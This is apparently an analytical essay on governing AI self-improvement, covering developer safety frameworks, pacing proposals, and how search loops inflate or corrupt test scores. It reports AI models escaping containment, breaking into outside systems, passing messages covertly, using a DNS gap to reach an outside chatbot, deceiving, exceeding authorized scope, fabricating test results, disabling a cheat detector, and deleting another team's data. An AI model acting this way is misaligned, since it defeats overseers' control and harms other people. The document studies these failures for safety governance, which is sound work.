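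The episode is a good argument against relying on people to notice warnings while agents carry on working. It is a weaker argument against requiring human approval of each generation, because each successor then has to wait for the reviewer. Slow review would delay the successor without reducing safety, though the delay will make a company want to shorten the review.

A successor that no reviewer can understand is a harder case. Adding approvers won't help, since the company's reviewer, the outside panel and the auditors would all face the same difficulty. If none of them can explain why the successor is safe, requiring their approval is useful only if they are willing to withhold it.

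### Where one generation ends

Approving each generation also requires people to be able to tell where one begins. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI's account of how its team used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, to improve the training of later versions and to help deploy them. An early version had therefore contributed to its successor before OpenAI released either one.

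The boundary between generations is even less clear for scaffolds. The LessWrong essay *recursive self improvement is three different things* distinguishes improvement of the scaffold, which is already happening with coding agents, from two other processes, and argues that they have different implications for governance. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" refers to. This is a practical problem for anyone writing a rule, because the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 turns produced no new generation if the "self" is the language model, but almost every turn produced one if it is the agent's code.

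A company can avoid much of this problem by deciding for itself where one generation ends and the next begins. It could define a successor as any version that gains the ability to propose further changes, or gets new permissions or new users. Between approvals, the last approved version would make all the edits, and the search would run in a sandbox. Each week, a person would compare the best candidate with the last approved version, so that many small changes couldn't add up without review.

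The Darwin Gödel Machine's results suggest that the resulting loss in performance would be tolerable, because the search kept more than half of its SWE-bench gain even when the initial agent made every edit. A company that approved a new proposer every week would probably keep more, since its proposer would never be more than a week old. This approach is harder to apply to a model in training, because developers may use unfinished versions every day. They could still require approval before an unfinished version starts changing the training or evaluation of the next one.

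### Rivals and the pacing debate

Even a well-designed approval process puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals don't have one. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) treats the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a game in which another party faces the same choice, and argues that people lack clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes.

A simple example shows why the details matter. Suppose that two developers can each start or wait, and that if either starts, both face a 10% risk of disaster. A second start adds no further risk. Getting ahead is worth 1, staying level 0.5 and falling behind 0, while a disaster costs 10. If the rival waits, waiting is worth 0.5 and starting is worth

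$$0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 10 = -0.1$$

so it is better to wait. If the rival starts, waiting is worth $-1$ and starting is worth

$$0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 10 = -0.55$$

so it is better to start. Each developer should do whatever the other does, and both are better off if both wait. Here, reliable proof that the rival is waiting would solve the problem.

But if both developers put the risk at 1%, each is better off starting whether or not its rival waits. Starting is worth 0.89 if the rival waits and about 0.40 if it doesn't. Proof that the rival was waiting would then change neither developer's decision, and only an outside penalty could stop them from starting. The disagreement over whether "rivals do not wait" is therefore partly about how dangerous self-improvement is.

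Some proposals include ways to prove compliance or penalize violations. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on frontier development can be verified and independently audited. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in capability but preserve access to current, safe applications. Ginns and colleagues doubt that a moratorium is realistic, since every leading developer in every major jurisdiction would have to join and no such agreement is in sight. They offer their structure as a way to manage without one. However, a company that adopted it alone would still lose time to its rivals, so the structure probably needs legal backing too.

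The broader debate is over "pacing", or deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. In an open letter, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. They did not ask for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages in support of the letter.

Others want immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. AI Safety Connect and two other organizations urged governments to limit it in their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued during the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Four days later, the Future of Life Institute's policy director called for pressure on AI companies in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement* (Brakel, 2026).

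Pesce (2026) argues in *Delayed Neutrons* that AI's self-improvement is governable because certain delays slow it to a speed at which institutions can act, and that these delays are eroding. Pesce compares them to the small share of neutrons in a nuclear reactor that arrive late, which slows the chain reaction enough for people to control it. On this view, human approval of each generation is useful partly because it restores a delay.

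The case against pacing is that it would also delay the benefits of AI. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* warns that oversight would face urgent problems if years of progress happened in months, but predicts that the benefits would also arrive much sooner. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, therefore propose targeted pacing. The government would identify the automated research activities that carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. It would then give companies incentives to move people and computing power from those activities into safety research, defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and wider use of existing AI.

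Fist and Khan argue that innovation as a whole need not slow down. This is plausible for computing power, which can run a biology model as easily as an experiment on training methods. It is less obvious for researchers, whose skills are harder to transfer. Fist and Khan are more convincing when they recommend preparing now, even though the risks are uncertain. If the danger becomes obvious before anyone has a careful plan, politicians may adopt a crude one, such as the proposed ban on AI data centres that Fist and Khan cite.

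One of their goals is to extend the American lead in AI so that the United States has more time to manage the risks. A reader objected that this would presumably mean speeding up the work that pacing is meant to restrain. The objection seems right unless the lead comes from something else, such as slowing competitors. A six-month lead also allows at most six months of caution, and less if the rival speeds up in response.

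Any threshold would depend on information that companies now control. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned a report in which METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, he adds, over a stated concern that it might help competitors. Fist and Khan put transparency about automated research first on their list of goals. A regulator would need at least confidential access to such evidence before it could say which generation should wait.

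## Frontier developers' frameworks, which set gates by capability

A rule that requires approval for every successor has to define what counts as a successor. Frontier developers mostly avoid this problem by basing their release rules on what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards. For example, a model might cross one when it can help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine developers whose policies contain such thresholds, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

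### Why judge the product and not the process

Suppose two companies sell coding agents that can break into well-protected servers, one written by hand and the other produced by a search loop. A criminal could do the same damage with either agent, so a rule that covered only the products of search would miss the hand-written one. It would also burden harmless products such as the formula that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres, which can't attack anything, however many variants the search tried.

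Capability thresholds also let a company choose its safeguards before it has a finished product to sell. In 2023, the UK government recommended that developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if those safeguards are missing. As with Soni's release gates, setting the standard in advance prevents the company from adjusting it to fit the results.

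Setting gates by capability depends on tests that bring out everything a system can do, and METR lists such testing among the common aims of developers' policies. Testers who use a weak scaffold can easily underestimate what a system can do, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's results showed.

Capability tests also show little about how a system behaves when nobody asks it to cause harm. This matters less for misuse, because the person misusing the system supplies the harmful intent. But when an agent works alone for hours, its habits matter as much as its abilities. Developers have therefore added behaviour tests to their frameworks, and in September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model because of such tests.

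### Anthropic's thresholds and Risk Reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. It has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What AI systems could do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Maintain or improve its current filters, access controls and security |
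| New types of such weapons | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Report on the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
| Automated research | Fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Log and analyze all critical AI development, test alignment, invest in security and publish the findings |

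For each threshold, Anthropic also recommends more demanding safeguards for the whole industry. For example, once AI can automate research, a developer should be able to make a strong case that no insider, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard unilaterally.

The policy's main instrument is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report describes the company's position as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must explain how its models might cause a catastrophe, and describe the evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour and the safeguards in place. It must also estimate the remaining risk, state whether it believes it has crossed any threshold, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible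 Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors create anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

Anthropic doesn't issue a Risk Report for each new model, but it must publish a separate risk analysis if it publicly deploys one significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed.

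The Risk Report covers models that only Anthropic's staff use if they could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that such a model is in internal use, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report must discuss whether the decision to deploy the model still seems reasonable. Under the policy, Anthropic must explain these internal deployments, but a model doesn't have to pass a test before it is deployed internally. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a review before internal deployment, which suggests that the company's practice goes further than its policy.

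In that report, Anthropic argues that risk is low through a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Two of the models were unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's staff were already using the more capable one heavily. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

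The report also disclosed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors, as Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering this serious lapse, which is a good argument for regular reports. The lapse also shows that the safeguards in a company's policy may not be the ones actually running.

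### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automated research.

Dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the baseline rate. Progress here is multiplicative. In Anthropic's example, a year of baseline progress triples computing power and triples the efficiency of algorithms, for a combined growth factor of 9. At double the rate, one year contains two such years, so the factor is $9^2 = 81$. If $G$ is the growth factor for one year, the condition is

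$$\log G_{\text{now}} \geq 2 \max\left(\log G_{\text{expected}},\ \log G_{\text{fastest}}\right)$$

where $G_{\text{expected}}$ is the growth that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and $G_{\text{fastest}}$ is the fastest it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

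Anthropic revised this definition twice in 2026. The February version referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) explained in April that some readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. It therefore clarified in the new wording that capabilities have to improve twice as fast. This is a harder condition to meet, because doubling research work doesn't necessarily double its results.

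The July revision dealt with a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research while something else slows it down. If a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress but AI tools restored it to normal, Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. That makes sense if the aim is to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. However, AI would be contributing half of the progress, and staff might already find it hard to follow how the next model was developed. A threshold based on the pace of progress doesn't measure how well staff understand that process.

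### How Anthropic met its threshold in November 2026

Anthropic announced in a prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that it had already been late to identify one. On November 10, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

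One day earlier, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document that describes the model's tests and safeguards. In it, the company judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Acting on expectations makes sense because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place. A company that waits for the benchmark will always be late. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts, because the company didn't disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

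METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) indicates how close the decision was. Anthropic had reported in August that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the private version of the report, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private report's figures that the acceleration was 1.97. With a baseline factor of 9, this would mean growth of about 76 times in a year, compared with a threshold of 81. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by then.

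No measurement of AI progress is accurate enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so applying a gate that depends on this number requires judgement, which is a good reason to have an outsider check it. Under its policy, Anthropic must obtain an external review whenever a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that readers need to assess the conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and receives the report with only the redactions that the law requires. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer and can also request a review.

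A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. It is unclear whether any model meets this description after the November announcement, because the company has met the threshold on account of models that don't exist yet, and its newest released model doesn't meet it. The requirement for an external review, read strictly, may therefore not apply to the next Risk Report. Anthropic may well arrange a review anyway, since it gave METR access to the August report before announcing that it had met the threshold. The speed of external review is also a concern, since METR published its view of the July models on November 5, almost four months later.

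### Which OpenAI framework applies

OpenAI's rules are spread over several documents. The basic one is still the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which has two capability levels. If a model reaches High capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI won't deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

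A Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report describes the protections and the evidence that they work. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews both reports and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

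OpenAI's 2025 framework sets separate thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognize this from an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or from a generation of model improvement taking a fifth as long as it did in 2024, sustained for several months.

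OpenAI's Critical level therefore requires roughly a fivefold speedup, whereas Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling. The baselines differ, so the comparison is rough, but a company whose rate of progress had tripled could be past Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's High level might apply much earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work. This figure measures how much the agents work, not how much they accomplish, so it doesn't establish whether they are equivalent to good mid-career engineers.

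In May 2026, OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies the relevant parts of the company's approach to legal requirements in California and the European Union. It allows for risk assessments throughout a model's life, including during development and after release. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation".

On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework and needed an approach that extended beyond it. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to classify the company's new model. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement since then, but it now sets out further requirements for each stage of a model's life.

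### Reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. A detailed account is available from 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* ("OpenAI publishes safety measures for AI under development in three stages"), a Japanese news report:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in sandboxes | Containment and monitoring |
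| Internal deployment | Real work by staff, outside the sandbox | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by the public and other organizations | Alignment, filters and later investigation |

Alignment here means that the model behaves as its developer intends. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. Unlike a capability threshold, this gate applies at every transition, and a model's behaviour can keep it from advancing.

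During research, OpenAI relies on containment because it doesn't think alignment alone can prevent harm yet. Frontier training runs without an internet connection, inside three layers of isolation, and teams of the company's strongest models continually try to break out. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The stop is built into the computing infrastructure, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in a program. OpenAI says it is strict at this stage because the models haven't finished their safety training, many of their actions happen without anyone watching, and research can involve unusually large systems, such as the 10,000 agents it set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

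When OpenAI deploys a model internally, the model gains access to the internet, staff's Slack messages and the company's source code, so its mistakes could affect the systems that build and run other models. Before this step, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour. Detection is easier if the model writes down its intention to cheat. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of staff's work with Codex, the company's coding agent, to see how the new model tends to behave.

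Replaying records of real work is a sensible way to choose test cases, because those tasks are close to what the model will do next. But the records come from people's work with earlier models, so they won't cover the new model's use if staff give it harder jobs or wider permissions. OpenAI therefore continues to monitor all internal use of frontier models, and it reviews the alerts from the internal stage before a public release. It also runs more tests and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers.

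OpenAI also wants to require a written safety argument before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as a comprehensive, structured and evidence-based argument about risk. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" in September 2026, published early guidelines, and was still working on a framework. A document that only lists safeguards can be useful, but a safety case would also have to explain why those safeguards are enough.

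Google DeepMind also uses safety cases. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for models that could speed up AI research to a potentially destabilizing level. In the September 2025 version, the company extended its safety case reviews from public releases to large-scale internal deployments of such models. This review is closer to a gate on internal use than anything in Anthropic's policy.

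xAI differs from most developers in another way, since METR found that its policy relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Outsiders can easily check whether a model's score is above a published limit. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction in 2024, when it stopped specifying its tests in advance because they might miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

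The weakness of gates that apply only before release became obvious in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, an OpenAI research model got past controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It had written files to an internal software package service, and agents that should have been separate used these files to exchange messages. OpenAI had no plans to release the model, so a release gate could not have prevented the break-in.

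OpenAI soon had to decide whether another model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level.

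This is the best example of a capability threshold working as intended. OpenAI had only preliminary evidence when it stopped the work, a few weeks before it was sure, and Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face break-in. If the company had waited for proof that the model was dangerous, the work would have continued through August.

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while it tested the safeguards in smaller runs. The company estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and it reported that the measures had considerably delayed its research.

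On September 20, an agent in an information-search training exercise found a gap in the settings of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. The new monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers.

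In August, OpenAI had set a standard for its most urgent alerts, under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the September alert was in this category, the response took several times longer than it should have. The incident is therefore good evidence that monitoring works, but weaker evidence that the human part of the gate does. The later promise of a stop within 35 seconds applies only after someone gives the order, so it wouldn't help if staff spent two hours deciding whether to give it. OpenAI has also since arranged for jobs to stop automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, which does address this delay.

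### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. According to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's alignment standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

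OpenAI had already classified an earlier Astra model as Critical and worked out safeguards for it. The reason for this decision was what the later model tended to do, which a threshold based only on capability would not have caught.

The scientists quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the halt. But Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily fix the underlying problem, and asked for evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If it passed only the tests its predecessor had failed, that would be weaker evidence than passing new ones. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, added that tests of a single agent can't always predict how a group of agents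 will behave.

Outsiders know too little to judge how strict the gate was. OpenAI has not published what it means by staying within scope, and Baronchelli noted that one can't tell from the available information how likely the model was to cause harm. The episode shows, as a written policy alone could not, that the company will withhold a nearly finished product because of how the product behaved.

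### Flexible commitments and their critics

In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. In the February 2026 rewrite, it replaced this promise with commitments that depend on what its competitors do.

If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. If only one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant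 effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay development or deployment.

These commitments leave out what may be the most likely situation, such as one where three companies have highly capable models and one of them has weak safeguards. Anthropic would have no obligation to delay in that case, because it is not in the lead and not all of its competitors are safe. It remains free to pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so in other circumstances. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

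Anthropic says it made the change because the overall risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened when it wrote the policy. OpenAI has a similar provision, reported by The Decoder, under which it may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

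Anthropic also argues that detailed rules go out of date, and its own history supports this. The first version of its policy required evaluations every three months, with a large safety margin between a model's abilities and the next threshold. Within about a year, Anthropic had found that the schedule left too little time for thorough testing and that nobody could estimate the margin with confidence. It now prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue, and it publishes goals in a separate roadmap that it can revise. Such flexible goals can evidently produce real work, since *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met one almost three months early. The company had built an automated system for finding ways around its bioweapon filters and compared it with the combined efforts of outside participants in its bug bounties.

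Critics object mainly that under such commitments a company judges itself. Barez wants independent oversight, so that the decision to release a model doesn't depend on a voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wants governments to set enforceable limits. Anthropic's record in 2026 gives this criticism some force. The company revised its policy four times between April and July, and it changed the definition of its threshold for automated research twice in the months before meeting it. Anthropic published the revisions and gave plausible reasons for them. But when a company can redefine a threshold it is close to meeting, outsiders have to trust that the new definition is better and not just more convenient for the company.

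Anthropic partly agrees with its critics. It writes that having third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate is probably the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes principles for legislation and argues that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

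The argument about competitors is also much stronger for some risks than for others. If a rival already sells a model that helps people attack computer systems, withholding a similar model may prevent little harm. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make it safer for a company to give its own model access to its source code, or to run it in a sandbox with a gap in the DNS settings. Other developers were also training powerful models at the time of the July break-in, but that didn't reduce the harm to its victims. A company could reasonably make firm promises about containment and internal deployment whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's pauses suggest that it can keep such promises for at least a couple of weeks.

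## Whether search spoils the tests used to judge its results

Under each of these views, someone has to rely on test results, whether a statistician setting a gate, a reviewer approving a successor, or a company's board. A search can make those results misleading in three ways. Luck can raise the best candidate's score above its true ability. A candidate can raise its score without doing the work, which is called objective hacking. A candidate can also get better at its task but become less safe, which nobody will notice if the loop tests only the task. A remedy for one of these problems often does nothing about the others.

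### How luck inflates the best score

Suppose that a search produces 100 candidates, that every one of them truly succeeds half the time, and that the loop tests each on 100 tasks. Most will score close to 50%, but chance spreads the scores with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the best candidate will score about

$$0.5 + m_{100}\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.5 + 2.51 \times 0.05 \approx 0.625$$

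where $m_{100}$ is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the mean of a normal distribution and the highest of 100 random draws from it. The company would see a gain of 12.5 points, and none of it would be real.

A held-out test corrects this. On 100 new tasks, the winner will score 50% on average, because the luck that made it the winner doesn't carry over. The new score also has random error, but the error is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

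Reusing the held-out test gradually undoes the correction. Suppose the company runs a search like this every week, gives each winner the same held-out test, and after ten weeks releases the one that scored highest on it. The company has now used the test to choose among ten equal candidates, and the released one's score will average 57.7%. After 100 weeks, the average would be back at 62.5%. Choosing by score is enough to cause this, even if the proposer never sees a held-out question. The score becomes inflated faster if engineers look at the questions a winner failed and adjust the next search to suit.

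A search can find a better system even if the winner's score is inflated. If the candidates' true success rates also vary, with a standard deviation of 5 points around 50%, the top scorer will get about 68% on the test and have a true success rate of about 59%. Ability and luck contribute equally to the spread of scores here, so half of the winner's apparent lead over the average is real.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot look like a mixture of real improvement and luck. The best evolved agent scored 7.3 points lower on the full benchmark than on the 50 tasks that had guided the search, although the initial agent had scored about the same on both. That difference is only slightly more than the standard error of a 50-task test, so luck could account for all of it. More than two thirds of the gain remained on the full benchmark. In another run, Zhang and colleagues let the search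 use only Python tasks, and the resulting agent still did far better than the initial one in languages the search had never used, which luck on particular Python tasks can't explain.

Luck is the best understood of the three problems and the easiest to reduce. More test questions help, as does a strict gate such as PACE, which made no false commits in ZayxShawn's main experiment.

### The agent that removed the markers

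Adding questions to a test doesn't help if a candidate changes what the test measures. This happened in a separate run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, when Zhang and colleagues asked it to stop its agents from falsely reporting tool use.

The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one log, it made up the results of six passing tests. Sakana AI explains that these logs became part of the agent's context, so the agent later concluded that its changes had passed tests that had never run.

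To detect false reports, the researchers' code added special markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the model had imitated a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it earned one point if its log had no false reports, and a second if it also used real tools in every call to the model. Its final score was the average over the three tasks.

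The search ran for 150 turns. One agent scored 1.67 by legitimate means. Its lineage first improved the records of tool use, then tried various solutions, such as deleting invented results from the model's output. Another agent got a perfect 2.0 after only two edits. The second edit replaced the markers that the detector looked for with a record in a different format, although the instructions had forbidden changing them. The detector then found nothing and reported success whether or not the model was still inventing results.

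The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents. They found that objective hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the code, but hiding the code didn't prevent it. The edit's comment, "Use structured format instead of text markers", could describe an ordinary clean-up, and a reviewer who didn't know what the markers were for might well have approved it. The researchers could trace the perfect score to this edit because they had kept a record of every change.

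If a loop tries 150 edits and favours the highest score, an edit that disables the detector will do well whether or not the model that proposed it meant to cheat.

The obvious remedy is to put the detector where the agent can't edit it. In this case, the sandbox could have kept its own list of the commands that ran, and the researchers could have compared it with the agent's reports. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) follows this principle. It lets an agent edit its scaffold but keeps all the safeguards outside the scaffold. These include a fixed interface for running the agent, a check that rejects edits to anything but the scaffold, and a scan of the test runs for cheating. It also recommends that people review the evolved code before use. These precautions prevent tampering, but not every kind of objective hacking. The coding agent in *EvoTrainer*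 could read the solutions in a project's Git history without altering any safeguard.

### How often current models cheat

The language model inside an agent affects how often problems like this arise. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, publishes the share of test runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Some of the rates, including several reported by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, are:

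| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences near the top of the table could be due to chance, but the difference between 4% and 50% is much too large for that.

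Even the lowest rate is a problem for a search loop, because the loop makes so many attempts. If the imagined company's proposer cheated in 0.8% of its 200 edits a night, there would be at least one cheat on about 80% of nights. At 4.1%, there would be about eight every night. The acceptance gate would tend to keep them, since a successful cheat gets a high score. The rate for edits to a scaffold could be quite different from the rate on Gray Swan's tasks, but choosing a model that rarely cheats doesn't make it safe to skip the checks.

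Asking the agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable check either. In its tests of models' hacking abilities, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted as cheating any action that broke the rules or went outside the task's scope. It did not prompt any model to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models cheated, and when AISI asked them about it afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time. AISI used another language model to detect the cheating and treats its rates as lower bounds because this monitor may have missed some cases.

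A more dependable method is to plant a shortcut and record which agents take it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable shortcuts to an established benchmark of command-line and coding tasks, so that software can identify cheating without help from a person or another model. A company could do this at its release gate by leaving a file of answers within the agent's reach. The trap would catch only agents that used that shortcut, and the company would have to keep it out of the search. If the search penalized agents for opening the file, it would soon produce agents that left it alone, some of which might use a different shortcut.

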